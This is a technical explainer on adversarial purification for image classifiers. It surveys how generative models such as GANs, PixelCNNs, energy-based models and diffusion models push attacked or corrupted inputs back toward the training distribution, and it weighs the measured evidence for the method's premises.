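# Moving inputs back toward the training distribution at test time as a defence against model failure

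## Why models fail on unfamiliar inputs, and the idea of correcting the input

Adversarial purification is a method for protecting a trained machine-learning model from inputs it handles badly. A second model, trained to capture what ordinary data look like, alters each input before the first model processes it. This is meant to make unfamiliar inputs familiar while preserving their meaning. Researchers have developed purification mostly for image classifiers and mostly against attackers, who can make a classifier fail with changes too small for a person to notice. The same step could in principle also repair inputs that no attacker has altered, such as a foggy photograph or the drifting output of a simulator.

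### One classifier under three conditions

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers under attack and corruption, lists a standard WideResNet-28-10, a common type of convolutional network, as its baseline. The network sorts the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. It is right 94.78% of the time on test photographs from the same source as its training photographs. In RobustBench's corruption table, its accuracy is 73.46% on copies of those test photographs with blur, noise, fog and similar damage. Its accuracy is 0.0% when an attacker may shift every colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

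Training adjusts a network's parameters until its answers match the labels on the training images. Test images from the same source cover the same region of possible inputs, so a network can score well on them and still behave in almost any way elsewhere. A classifier with ten labels still returns one of them for an input outside that region, but training never compared its answers there with correct labels. An image can fall outside the region even if it differs only slightly, pixel by pixel, from an image inside it.

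Such inputs come from three sources, of which natural corruption is the most familiar. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built a standard test of it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, using 15 types of damage, including motion blur, snow and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. But what counts as unfamiliar depends on the training data. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that models trained on billions of web images have already seen blur and compression, so they designed six artificial distortions that hardly occur on the web. One large model that scored 99.8% on undistorted images scored 24.6% when pasted image patches covered parts of the object, and between 45.2% and 88.2% on the other five distortions. Further training on distorted images raised the 24.6% to 67.4%, so the patches had left much of the needed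 information in place. The best models tested still matched or beat the best of the 19 human participants, so an unfamiliar input does not guarantee a failure.

A system can also produce its own unfamiliar inputs. For example, a model that predicts the next state of a fluid may take each prediction as its next input. A small error in the first prediction makes the second input slightly unlike any state in the training data, so the model's next error is likely to be larger. Over hundreds of steps, the errors can compound until the simulated fluid no longer resembles a real one. The same happens to a driving policy that learned by copying an expert when a small steering mistake puts the car somewhere the expert never drove.

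The remaining source is an attacker who chooses the input in order to cause a mistake.

### Attacks, budgets and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that deep networks are vulnerable to such alterations. For an image x, they searched for the smallest change r that made the network assign a chosen wrong label to x + r. They succeeded for every network and every image they tried, and some of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data.

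In their comparison with random noise, they used handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in a small network with two hidden layers, but targeted changes with an average size of only 0.065 caused errors on every image. Even when noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, accuracy was still 51%. The direction of a change matters far more than its size, and random sampling rarely finds the harmful directions.

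To make attacks comparable, researchers fix a perturbation budget, which limits the size of the change δ that an attacker may make. They usually measure δ in one of two ways. The l-infinity size is the largest change to any single colour value, and the usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. The l2 size is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of all squared changes, and the usual limit is 0.5. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colours each, or 3,072 values. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an l2 size of 1.74, more than three times the usual l2 limit, so robustness figures for the two budgets are not directly comparable.

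Clean accuracy is the share of inputs a model classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack within a stated budget. Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish the corruption score, which averages over the kinds of damage a classifier may meet, from the adversarial score, which concerns the worst small change for that particular classifier. Ideally, robust accuracy would count the inputs for which no permitted δ causes an error. No attack can try every δ, so a measured figure is an upper limit that a better attack can lower. For example, one defended model on RobustBench scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, the leaderboard's standard set of attacks, but 64.20% once the evaluators added perturbations computed on the model it was built from.

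How far the figure falls depends on what the attacker knows. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works and may only be able to submit inputs and observe the answers. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. This last distinction is easy to overlook when testing purification, because an attacker with complete access to the classifier may know nothing about the purifier in front of it, in which case the attack is not adaptive.

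### Adversarial training, the main rival

The obvious remedy is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples throughout training and teach the model their correct labels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this practical with a fast way of generating the examples, and found that the training also lowered a digit classifier's error on ordinary test images. Any purifier has to compete with the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, which reaches 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255.

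Those results required a much larger model than the baseline and 300 million additional synthetic training images, 6,000 times the size of CIFAR-10's own training set. More typical adversarially trained models also have lower clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of them with ordinary models. The 98 models for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 averaged 87.49% clean accuracy, about 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. For CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the gap was 17.5 points, or 14.0 when the comparison included only exact architecture matches.

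Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) raise a different objection to adversarial training in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. They argue that most adversarially trained models defend only against the attack used in training, and that attempts to cover unseen attacks considerably reduce performance. The first claim is somewhat too strong if "attack" includes natural corruption. One network trained against l-infinity attacks scores 82.82% in RobustBench's corruption table, nine points above the standard baseline. That network is also larger and had more training data, so adversarial training may not explain the whole gain.

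### Where ordinary images lie

Purification starts from the idea that realistic images occupy a tiny part of the input space. Every CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, but nearly all points in that space look like television static. According to the manifold hypothesis, real data concentrate near the data manifold, a region with far fewer dimensions than the space around it (Song and Ermon, 2019, *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*). The manifold is like a two-dimensional sheet of paper hanging in a three-dimensional room. Moving along the sheet turns one plausible photograph into another, while stepping off it gives an image no camera would produce.

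Indirect evidence, as well as intuition, supports the hypothesis. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024), a survey, observes that the generative models that work best in practice tend to be able to represent such low-dimensional surfaces.

The density p(x) measures how concentrated the data are around the point x: high near the sheet, almost zero away from it. The score is the gradient of the logarithm of the density, ∇ log p(x), and can be pictured as an arrow at every point of the room, pointing in the direction in which log density rises fastest. A toy case shows what the arrows do. Let u be a position along the sheet and v the distance from it, and suppose that the data scatter around the sheet with a standard deviation σ, so that

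p(u, v) ∝ q(u) · exp(−v² / 2σ²),

where q(u) is the density along the sheet. The score then has two parts. Across the sheet it equals −v/σ², an arrow straight back toward the sheet that grows longer with distance. Along the sheet it equals the slope of log q(u), which points toward commoner kinds of image, whatever the picture originally showed. A purifier wants the pull back to the sheet. The sideways pull comes with it, and can carry an image of a rare bird toward a common one.

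As the sheet becomes thinner, σ shrinks and the arrow −v/σ² grows without limit. If the data lie exactly on a thin surface, the score does not exist. To fix this, Song and Ermon added a little Gaussian noise to the training images, which spreads some density over the whole space. This made the training converge in their CIFAR-10 experiment.

The true density of photographs is unknown, so a purifier needs a generative model, which learns to approximate it from a finite set of examples. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains why the score, the gradient of the log density, is convenient to learn. A network can assign any image x a number E(x), and exp(E(x)) is always positive, but turning it into a density means dividing by Z, the total of exp(E(x)) over all possible images, which is too large a sum to compute. The log density is E(x) − log Z, and because Z is the same for every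 image, it vanishes from the gradient. A model can therefore learn which way probability rises without learning how probable any image is. Diffusion models provide this kind of information by learning to remove Gaussian noise at many noise levels.

### Purify, then classify

An ordinary system passes an input image x to a classifier g and returns g(x). A purified system first applies a purifier f, which produces another image of the same size, and returns g(f(x)). *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) writes the attacker's input as x = x₀ + εη, where x₀ is a clean image, η is the direction of the change and ε is its size. The defence succeeds if g(f(x)) is the correct label for x₀. Most purifiers use random noise, so f can return different images for the same x.

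The best-known purifier, DiffPure, by Nie and colleagues, adds a moderate amount of Gaussian noise to the image, then removes it with a diffusion model. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) calls it the canonical diffusion-based defence for images. Older purifiers follow the score directly in small noisy steps, a procedure called Langevin dynamics.

The appeal is mostly practical. The classifier doesn't have to change, which helps when retraining would be expensive or when its owner can't access the training data. The purifier's developers train it on ordinary images, without reference to any classifier or attack, so they don't have to predict the attack and can use the same purifier with several classifiers. But every input has to pass through a generative model, often many times, before the system can answer.

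Whether g(f(x)) is right where g(x) was wrong depends on four premises.

1. Failing inputs lie off the data manifold. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets", which fits this premise but does not establish it. Some failures certainly lie elsewhere: the standard CIFAR-10 classifier gets about 5% of ordinary test photographs wrong, and moving those toward ordinary photographs offers no obvious help.

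2. The purifier can bring such inputs back. Training data are scarce away from the manifold, and *One-Line-of-Code Data Mollification Improves Optimization of Likelihood-based Generative Models* (2023) notes that estimates of density and score can fail badly there, a weakness that training on noisy data reduces. "Back" also needs care. Liu and Wei found that diffusion purifiers leave images farther from the clean originals than the attacked images were, so a return to the manifold need not be a return to the starting image.

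3. The meaning survives. Nie and colleagues add enough noise to drown the attack, but too much noise also erases the object, and the diffusion model then fills in a plausible picture of something else. *TARO* (2026), a proposal for a newer purifier, describes this as an intrinsic tension between robustness and fidelity.

4. An attacker cannot steer the purifier. Fog does not depend on which defence a system uses, so this premise matters only for attacks. An adaptive attacker can treat g(f(x)) as a single function and search for an x that the purifier itself turns into a misclassified image. Random noise in f makes the search harder, which is different from leaving nothing to find. NIST warns that researchers have repeatedly published defences after testing them against weak attackers, only for stronger attacks to break them. Its list of the most promising protections consists of adversarial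 training, formal verification and certified techniques such as randomized smoothing, which evaluates a model's predictions under noise. Purification is not on it.

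## How purifiers move an input toward probable regions

A purifier needs a rule for making an image more probable and a way to stop before the image turns into a different one. The rule comes from a generative model of ordinary images. Preserving the original image is harder, because the purifier's only record of it is the input, which may contain an attack.

### Searching near the input

Two early purifiers searched for a probable image close to the one they received. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator G turns a short list of numbers z into an image. After training on unattacked images, G produces images that resemble them. Given an input x, Defense-GAN looks for

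z* = the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖²

and passes G(z*) to the classifier in place of x. If the generator can draw digits but can't draw digits with an attack on top, its nearest output should leave the attack behind. The minimum is hard to find, so the search takes 200 gradient steps from each of 10 random starting points.

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, more search steps improved accuracy on unattacked images but eventually lowered it on attacked ones, because the generator had enough freedom to reproduce parts of the attack as well as the digit. A generator with too little range damages ordinary images because it can't reproduce them. Samangouei and colleagues warn that a badly trained GAN will hurt accuracy with or without an attack. Their main tests used small greyscale pictures of digits and clothing, which are much easier to model than photographs.

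Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, limited the change directly. For an input X, they sought the image X* that solves

maximise p(X*) subject to ‖X* − X‖∞ ≤ ε_defend,

so no colour value may move by more than ε_defend. Their generative model, a PixelCNN, writes the probability of an image as a product, with one factor for each colour value given all the values before it. Finding the best image in the box exactly is intractable, and gradient-based optimisers also struggled. PixelDefend therefore works through the image row by row. At each colour value, it computes the probabilities of all 256 possible settings and picks the most probable one within the permitted range. Corrections made near the top of the image feed into the predictions further down. But a choice that looks best given the pixels above can make the pixels below less probable, so the result need not be the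 most probable image in the box.

The box keeps the picture recognisable, but it also limits how much of an attack the purifier can undo. Song and colleagues chose an ε_defend somewhat larger than the attacker's budget, so the defender needs a rough estimate of the attack's size.

### Langevin chains on an energy landscape

*Stochastic Security* (Hill, Mitchell and Zhu, 2020) drops the box constraint and relies on a long random walk. Its generative model is an energy-based model, a network that assigns each image an energy U(x). The density is proportional to exp(−U(x)), so low energy means high probability and the score is −∇U(x). Training lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images sampled from the model, until the network assigns similar energies to both sets.

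To purify an input x, they set X₀ = x and repeat the Langevin update

X(k+1) = X(k) − (τ²/2) ∇U(X(k)) + τ Z(k),

where Z(k) is fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 and τ is 0.01. The middle term moves the image toward lower energy, and the last term shakes it. The balance between the two matters. When Hill and colleagues scaled the noise down, long chains ended in garish, oversaturated images, and when they scaled it up, the images became noisy. Realistic images appeared only in a narrow range around the original setting.

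A few steps achieve little because they add little noise. Without the gradient term, k steps would add noise with a standard deviation of τ√k to every colour value. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is about 0.03 after 10 steps, roughly the size of an 8/255 attack, and 0.39 after 1,500 steps. Random noise no larger than the attack is unlikely to cancel it, because the attack's direction is carefully chosen.

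In theory, a Langevin chain can remove any attack, because the distribution of X(k) approaches the model's distribution as the number of steps grows, regardless of the starting image. However, this also erases the original content, so a chain that starts from a cat and runs for long enough is as likely to end at a truck as a chain that starts from any other image.

Purification depends on an intermediate stage, which physicists call metastability. In the energy landscape, images of cats occupy one valley and images of trucks another, with high ground between them. A chain explores its own valley fairly quickly but rarely crosses into the next. It can therefore lose most traces of its exact starting point, including the attack, while the image still shows a cat. The chain has to run for enough steps to explore its valley but stop before it is likely to leave.

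Hill and colleagues trained the energy model without class labels, so its low-energy regions need not match the classifier's categories. On CIFAR-10 they matched well enough for the method to work. On CIFAR-100, which has finer categories, clean accuracy after purification was only 51.7%. Hill and colleagues suggest that keeping images more stable during sampling would help on tasks that depend on precise details.

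Their step-count experiment on CIFAR-10 used attacks of up to 8/255 computed on the classifier alone, which ignore the purifier.

| Langevin steps | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.30% | 0.00% |
| 10 | 95.86% | 0.01% |
| 1,500 | 84.12% | 78.91% |

Ten purification steps barely changed accuracy on either clean or attacked images. With 1,500 steps, most attacked images regained their correct labels, but clean accuracy fell by about 11 points. The attack lowered accuracy by only another 5 points, so most of the remaining errors came from the purifier and the classifier's own mistakes. In separate tests with an adaptive attack, chains of up to 100 steps gave almost no protection, and the benefit levelled off at around 2,000 steps.

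Long chains only help if the model's images stay realistic throughout. Many energy models produce convincing images after a short chain but oversaturated ones after a long chain, and a classifier trained on ordinary photographs can't label the oversaturated images reliably. Hill and colleagues fixed this by training first with Adam, an adaptive optimiser that quickly made the images from short chains realistic, and then with plain stochastic gradient descent at a low learning rate, which gradually did the same for long chains.

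Hill and colleagues also trained the same network with Adam throughout, and its long chains failed to preserve high clean accuracy. This comparison is more informative than their results for two earlier energy models, whose accuracies on attacked images after 1,500 steps were 37.5% and 23.8%, because those models differed in other ways too. For example, one kept the chain inside a small ball around the input, which Hill and colleagues suspect preserved part of the attack.

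### Learning the score by denoising

Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, objected that more than 1,000 steps per image is impractical. They also pointed out that an energy model learns the energy U, whereas purification uses only its gradient. A model can estimate energies fairly accurately and still give poor directions. They proposed training a network to remove noise, so that it learns the directions directly.

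Tweedie's formula explains why denoising teaches a network the score. Take a clean image x with density p(x), and add Gaussian noise to get y = x + σε. The density of noisy images is

q(y) = ∫ p(x) N(y; x, σ²I) dx,

where N(y; x, σ²I) is the density at y of a Gaussian centred on x. Differentiating this Gaussian with respect to y multiplies it by (x − y)/σ², so

∇q(y) = ∫ p(x) N(y; x, σ²I) · (x − y)/σ² dx.

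Now divide both sides by q(y). The left side becomes ∇ log q(y). The right side becomes the average of (x − y)/σ² over all the clean images that could have produced y, weighted by how probable each one is given y. Rearranging gives Tweedie's formula:

E[x | y] = y + σ² ∇ log q(y).

The guess at the clean image x with the lowest average squared error is the noisy image y plus σ² times the score of the noisy density. A network that learns to make this guess has therefore learned that score. Yoon and colleagues trained their network s(y) by denoising score matching, which minimises the average of ‖y + σ²s(y) − x‖², up to a constant factor that depends on the noise level.

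The formula gives an average, which may not itself be a plausible image. Suppose the data consist of only two numbers, −1 and +1, equally common. The best guess is then tanh(y/σ²). For y = 0.8, this is 0.997 when σ = 0.5, almost exactly one of the data points, but 0.20 when σ = 2, which is close to neither. With images, a single denoising step from high noise tends to give a blurred mixture of possibilities, so diffusion models usually denoise in many small steps.

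Yoon and colleagues called their purifier Adaptive Denoising Purification (ADP). It first adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to the input x′, then follows the learned score without adding any more:

x₀ = x′ + ε,
x(t) = x(t−1) + α(t−1) · s(x(t−1)).

The initial noise is eight times as large as the 8/255 limit on the attack, so it should mask most of the attack. It also makes the input more like the noisy images on which the score network trained. The network does not take the noise level as an input, so ADP has to estimate a suitable step size α. ADP makes a tiny trial move, measures how much the score changes, and chooses a step that should shrink the score by about 5%. It repeats these steps until the score is close to zero. ADP runs the whole process with 10 different noise samples and averages the classifier's output probabilities.

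Yoon and colleagues report that this made purification much shorter, with only a few steps needed. They also report that dropping the noise from the updates raised accuracy faster than Langevin sampling did, although the updates are then no longer guaranteed to converge to the model's distribution.

Adding more initial noise weakens the attack but also destroys information in the image. In one set of CIFAR-10 tests with attacks computed on the classifier alone, a noise level of 0.05 gave 93.4% accuracy on clean images but only 66.9% on attacked ones. Raising it to 0.10 increased accuracy on attacked images to 87.1% and barely lowered clean accuracy, to 93.1%. At 0.40, the attack made little difference, but the noise had destroyed so much information that accuracy fell to 77.4% on clean images and 75.8% on attacked ones. The best level also depends on the attacker. Against an adaptive attack,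 0.25 was the best of the levels tested.

### Adding noise and running a diffusion model backward

DiffPure, the purifier by Nie and colleagues, also starts by adding noise, but removes it with a full diffusion model. According to *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023), Blau and colleagues developed a very similar method at about the same time, and others have since applied the approach to 3D data and audio.

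A diffusion model describes a gradual change from an ordinary image at time t = 0 to pure noise at t = 1. Because all the noise is Gaussian, DiffPure can jump directly to the chosen time t*:

x(t*) = √α(t*) · x_a + √(1 − α(t*)) · ε,

where x_a is the possibly attacked input and ε is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The factor α(t) falls from 1 toward 0 as t increases, at a rate set by a noise schedule β(t):

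α(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds).

In the usual schedule for this kind of model, β rises from 0.1 to 20. With this schedule, the image keeps about 95% of its contrast at t* = 0.1, Nie and colleagues' main setting for CIFAR-10. Relative to the image, the added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly five times the 8/255 attack limit.

The reverse process runs from t* back to 0:

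dx = −½ β(t) [x + 2s(x, t)] dt + √β(t) dw̄.

Here s(x, t) is the learned score at noise level t, and dw̄ is a small amount of fresh random noise. Since t is decreasing, dt is negative. For a computer step of length Δ, the equation becomes

x ← x + ½ β(t) Δ [x + 2s(x, t)] + √(β(t)Δ) · z,

with z a new sample of Gaussian noise. The x inside the brackets restores the contrast that the forward process removed, and the score moves the image toward probable regions. Nie and colleagues used steps of 0.001, so t* = 0.1 requires about 100 calls to the network.

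The fresh noise added during denoising makes the result a random sample from the clean images that could plausibly have produced x(t*). A deterministic version drops this noise and replaces 2s with s in the equation above. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was slightly higher (90.8% versus 89.0%), but it was much weaker against adaptive attacks.

Hill and colleagues' Langevin chain uses a single score function to set the direction of every step, whereas DiffPure's network takes the noise level as an input and has learned a different score for each level. It has therefore trained on noisy images like those it processes during purification. Nie and colleagues offered this as a possible reason why DiffPure did better than a Langevin chain built from the same diffusion model.

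They varied t* by task, using 0.1 for CIFAR-10, 0.15 for ImageNet (a dataset of larger photographs in 1,000 classes), and 0.4 or 0.5 for large photographs of faces, which they tested with a larger attack budget of 16/255. Raising t* from 0.4 to 0.5 lowered clean accuracy from 93.9% to 93.8% at detecting eyeglasses and from 89.8% to 87.6% at detecting smiles. The right amount of noise therefore depends partly on which details the classifier needs. Designers are still adjusting it, and newer purifiers such as *NADD* (2026) amplify the noise.

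### Pulling the result toward the input

Wang and colleagues designed the Guided Diffusion Model for Purification (GDMP) to ease DiffPure's trade-off between removing the attack and keeping the picture. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* explains that GDMP uses the attacked image to guide the reverse process. The guidance pulls the emerging image toward the input, which should allow more noise to be added without losing the subject of the picture. The designer also has to choose the strength of this pull.

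Bayes' rule gives a simple version of this pull. The probability of a clean image x, given the attacked image x_a, is

p(x | x_a) ∝ p(x) · p(x_a | x).

If the attack behaved like Gaussian noise with variance ρ², the gradient of the log of this probability would be

s(x) + (x_a − x)/ρ².

The score moves the image toward more probable images, while the other term pulls it toward the input x_a, more strongly when ρ² is small. Treating the perturbation as Gaussian is only a convenience, because an attacker chooses it deliberately. The pull toward x_a also cannot separate the original picture from the attack, because x_a contains both.

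Nie and colleagues tried this combination in a Langevin chain. They tested values of ρ² from 0.001 to 100, and the best was 100, which makes the pull almost negligible. This is evidence against a simple pixel-by-pixel pull, but it may not apply to guided diffusion, where the noise can mask the attack before the guidance acts. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization* (Zhang, Luo and Zhang, 2023) quotes good results for GDMP on CIFAR-10, with 93.5% clean accuracy and 90.1% accuracy on attacks computed without taking the purifier into account.

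### Purification as optimisation

Zhang and colleagues' own purifier, Score-Opt, treats the problem as a direct search for the clean image that best explains the input. Taking the negative logarithm of Bayes' rule gives a quantity to minimise:

−log p(x) − log p(x_a | x).

The first term is the prior, which favours ordinary images, and the other measures fidelity to the input. A diffusion model doesn't supply log p(x) cheaply, so Score-Opt replaces the prior with a test based on denoising. By Tweedie's formula, the model's best guess at a clean image from a noisy image y is

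D(y; t) = y + σₜ² s(y, t),

where σₜ is the noise level at time t. Score-Opt adds noise to the current image x, denoises the result in one step and measures the change:

L(x) = average of ‖D(x + σₜε; t) − x‖² over noise samples and noise levels.

The denoised version of an ordinary photograph x should be close to x. If x contains an attack, the denoiser tends to leave the attack out, which makes the difference larger. Using the gradient to reduce L should therefore remove the attack. Zhang and colleagues derived this loss from an upper bound on the exact objective, then simplified the weights on the noise levels, so the search only approximates the one given by Bayes' rule.

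They compared three ways of balancing the prior against fidelity:

- **Prior only.** The search starts at x_a and minimises L(x). This works for a small number of steps, but with more steps the image drifts toward the most common kinds of picture, and accuracy falls on both clean and attacked inputs.
- **Prior plus pixel distance.** Adding λ‖x − x_a‖² keeps the image close to the input. Clean accuracy stays high, but accuracy on attacked images drops sharply, and the result depends heavily on λ.
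- **Prior plus denoised distance.** This version compares D(x + σₜε₁; t) with D(x_a + σₜε₂; t), the denoised versions of the current image and the input. Both accuracies level off as the search continues.

The result for pixel distance agrees with Nie and colleagues' finding that a strong pull toward the raw input does more harm than good. Comparing denoised images avoids much of the problem because denoising removes some of the attack from the input before the comparison. Zhang and colleagues found that the prior alone also worked well with only a few steps, and was faster.

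Score-Opt has two main versions. One updates the image itself, picking a random noise level at each step. The other updates a noisy copy of the image and then denoises it in one step using Tweedie's formula. Unlike DiffPure, neither version has to move through the noise levels in order.

For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used between 5 and 20 steps, and varied the step count and noise level by kind of attack. A real defender doesn't know which attack an input contains, so the reported results are somewhat optimistic. The effect may be small, though, because the other settings they tried changed accuracy on attacked images by less than four points.

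### Cost and randomness

The table compares the methods' computation for one CIFAR-10 image, except for Defense-GAN, where it uses the settings for MNIST.

| Purifier | Calls to the generative model | Source of randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Defense-GAN | 2,000, with gradients (200 steps from 10 starting points) | Starting points |
| PixelDefend | 3,072, one for each colour value | None |
| Hill and colleagues | 1,500 per chain, with gradients; 150 chains | Noise at every step |
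| ADP | Two per step for a few steps; 10 runs | Noise before the first step |
| DiffPure | About 100 | Noise before and during the reverse process |
| Score-Opt | 5 to 20 optimisation steps, with gradients | Noise at every step |

GDMP is missing from the table, but it keeps the step-by-step reverse process, so it has the same basic cost problem as DiffPure.

The number of network calls is a poor guide to running time because the networks differ greatly in size. Hill and colleagues' energy model has fewer than 700,000 parameters, while ADP's score network has 29.7 million. The energy model could run 1,500 steps on a batch of 100 images in about 13 seconds, or 0.13 seconds per image. DiffPure took 10.6 seconds to purify and classify one CIFAR-10 image at t* = 0.1, compared with 0.055 seconds for the classifier alone. Part of the gap between DiffPure and the energy model comes from different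 hardware and the efficiency of batch processing. Hill and colleagues also average 150 chains to make one prediction, which would take about 20 seconds at the same rate.

Zhang and colleagues timed DiffPure-style denoising and Score-Opt in the same study, which makes the comparison fairer. A hundred denoising steps took 3.3 seconds per image, while Score-Opt took 0.36 seconds for five steps and 1.2 seconds for 20. Score-Opt is faster overall only because it needs fewer steps. Each of its steps takes about twice as long as a denoising step, and uses more memory, because it computes a gradient through the diffusion network.

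Diffusion purifiers may not need 100 steps either. When Zhang and colleagues ran a DiffPure-style purifier on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was 61.5% with one denoising step, 69.9% with 20 and 67.0% with 80. They tested only 512 images, so the difference between 20 and 80 steps may be due to chance, but there was no sign that the extra 60 steps helped.

Randomness adds a different cost, since the same image can receive different labels on different runs. Hill and colleagues dealt with this by defining the classifier's answer as the average of its outputs over all possible purifications:

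F(x) = E[f(T(x))],

where T(x) is one random purification of x and f gives the classifier's raw score for each class. This average doesn't vary from run to run, but a computer can only estimate it from a limited number of chains. For many images, the predicted label still varied when they averaged about 10 chains, but was consistently correct with about 150.

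## Measurements of whether failing inputs lie off the data manifold

The first premise of purification is that failing inputs lie off the data manifold. Researchers have tested this by measuring where attacked images lie relative to the manifold and by looking for mistakes on images that lie on it.

### Attacked images under a generative model

Song and colleagues based PixelDefend on such a measurement. They trained a PixelCNN on unattacked CIFAR-10 images, then attacked a separate classifier with the usual budget of 8/255. The PixelCNN had no information about the classifier or the attacks, but it typically gave attacked images likelihoods several orders of magnitude lower than those of unattacked images.

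To test a single image, they compared its likelihood with those of the N training images. If T of the training images are no more probable than the new image, its p-value is

p = (T + 1) / (N + 1).

An image from the same source as the training data is equally likely to take any rank among the training images, so the p-values of such images should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 50,000 training images, a new image that is at least as probable as only 499 of them gets p = 0.01. The p-values of ordinary test images were spread nearly evenly, which suggests that the PixelCNN had not just memorised its training set. Those of attacked images were clearly uneven, though less so for two attacks that search for the smallest change that works.

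Random noise also gave images low likelihoods, but it did not reduce accuracy as much. An improbable image can therefore still be easy to classify. The measurement shows that attacked images are unusual, but it does not establish that this is why the classifier fails.

### Attacks that leave the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, measured distance to the manifold more directly. They created FONTS, a synthetic dataset of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. Because a few settings determine each image, they could search those settings for the valid image nearest to an attacked one. That nearest image was almost always the original test image, so the attack had moved the image nearly at right angles to the manifold. They found the same on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters,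 where they approximated the manifold around each image from its 50 nearest neighbours.

This is the best evidence for the first premise, because projecting the attacked image onto the manifold would undo the attack almost exactly. However, the FONTS search could not return a different letter because it kept the letter and font at their true values, which a real purifier would not be given.

Even a change in a random direction moves an input mostly off the manifold. If the manifold has d dimensions in a space of D dimensions, such a change has on average only d/D of its squared length along the manifold. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates that the photographs in one CIFAR-10 class vary in about 10 to 20 dimensions out of 3,072, so this share is below 1%. Such estimates can be too low when samples are few,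 but even 100 dimensions would give a share of only about 3%.

Salvatore and colleagues also suggest that mistakes lie so close to ordinary images because the region a classifier assigns to each class has so many dimensions. They started from images of random noise and adjusted each one until a standard WideResNet-28-10 assigned a chosen class more than 90% confidence. The resulting images for each class spread over about 3,060 dimensions. A region with that many dimensions passes close to almost any image, so a small step off the manifold can reach the wrong class. Part of the spread comes from the random starting images, but the result still means that the classifier's high-confidence regions can be reached from all over the input space. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional class regions tended to have higher robust accuracy, a correlation that fits the explanation but doesn't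 establish a cause.

Real attacks also contain a small part that runs along the manifold. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) separates the two parts with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and reconstructs it. In an attack on a handwritten 8, the off-manifold part was hard to interpret, while the on-manifold part began to open the loops of the 8 to make a 2. A purifier that projected images perfectly onto the manifold would remove the off-manifold part but leave the on-manifold part in place.

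### Mistakes on the manifold

Stutz and colleagues also attacked along the manifold on purpose. For each class, they trained a generative model with a decoder, dec, that turns a short code z into an image. They then searched for a small change ζ to the code that would

maximise the classifier's loss on dec(z + ζ), with no entry of ζ larger than 0.3.

The result counts as an on-manifold adversarial example if the classifier mislabels it but the original label is still the most probable under the true data distribution. Nobody knows that distribution for real images, so the study relied on the separate decoder for each class to preserve the label. The attacks made meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. On-manifold adversarial examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones.

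Stutz and colleagues then trained classifiers on 250 to 40,000 images. More training data lowered both the ordinary test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks, but hardly changed that of ordinary attacks. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, realistic images that the classifier hasn't learned to label. The relationship was weaker on small pictures of clothing. On photographs of faces, most of the on-manifold examples didn't look very realistic, so some had probably left the true manifold.

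Diffusion models can now produce such images for larger photographs. *NatADiff* (2025) generated adversarial images for 12 pairs of classes and plotted the features that a classifier computed from them. The images formed clusters between the true class and the attack's target class. These plots compress many dimensions into two and can distort distances, so they are weak evidence of the images' exact location. But a diffusion purifier may change these images little, because a diffusion model generated them.

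With real photographs, an error labelled "on-manifold" may in fact lie slightly off the manifold. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, avoided this problem by using a manifold with an exact formula. Their data lay on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier had to tell which sphere a point was on. They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. They then searched for errors while keeping each point's distance from the centre fixed, so that it stayed exactly on its sphere.

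The search found errors close to most points. On the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error was 0.18, whereas the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. These errors already lie on the spheres, so projecting them onto the spheres would not move them.

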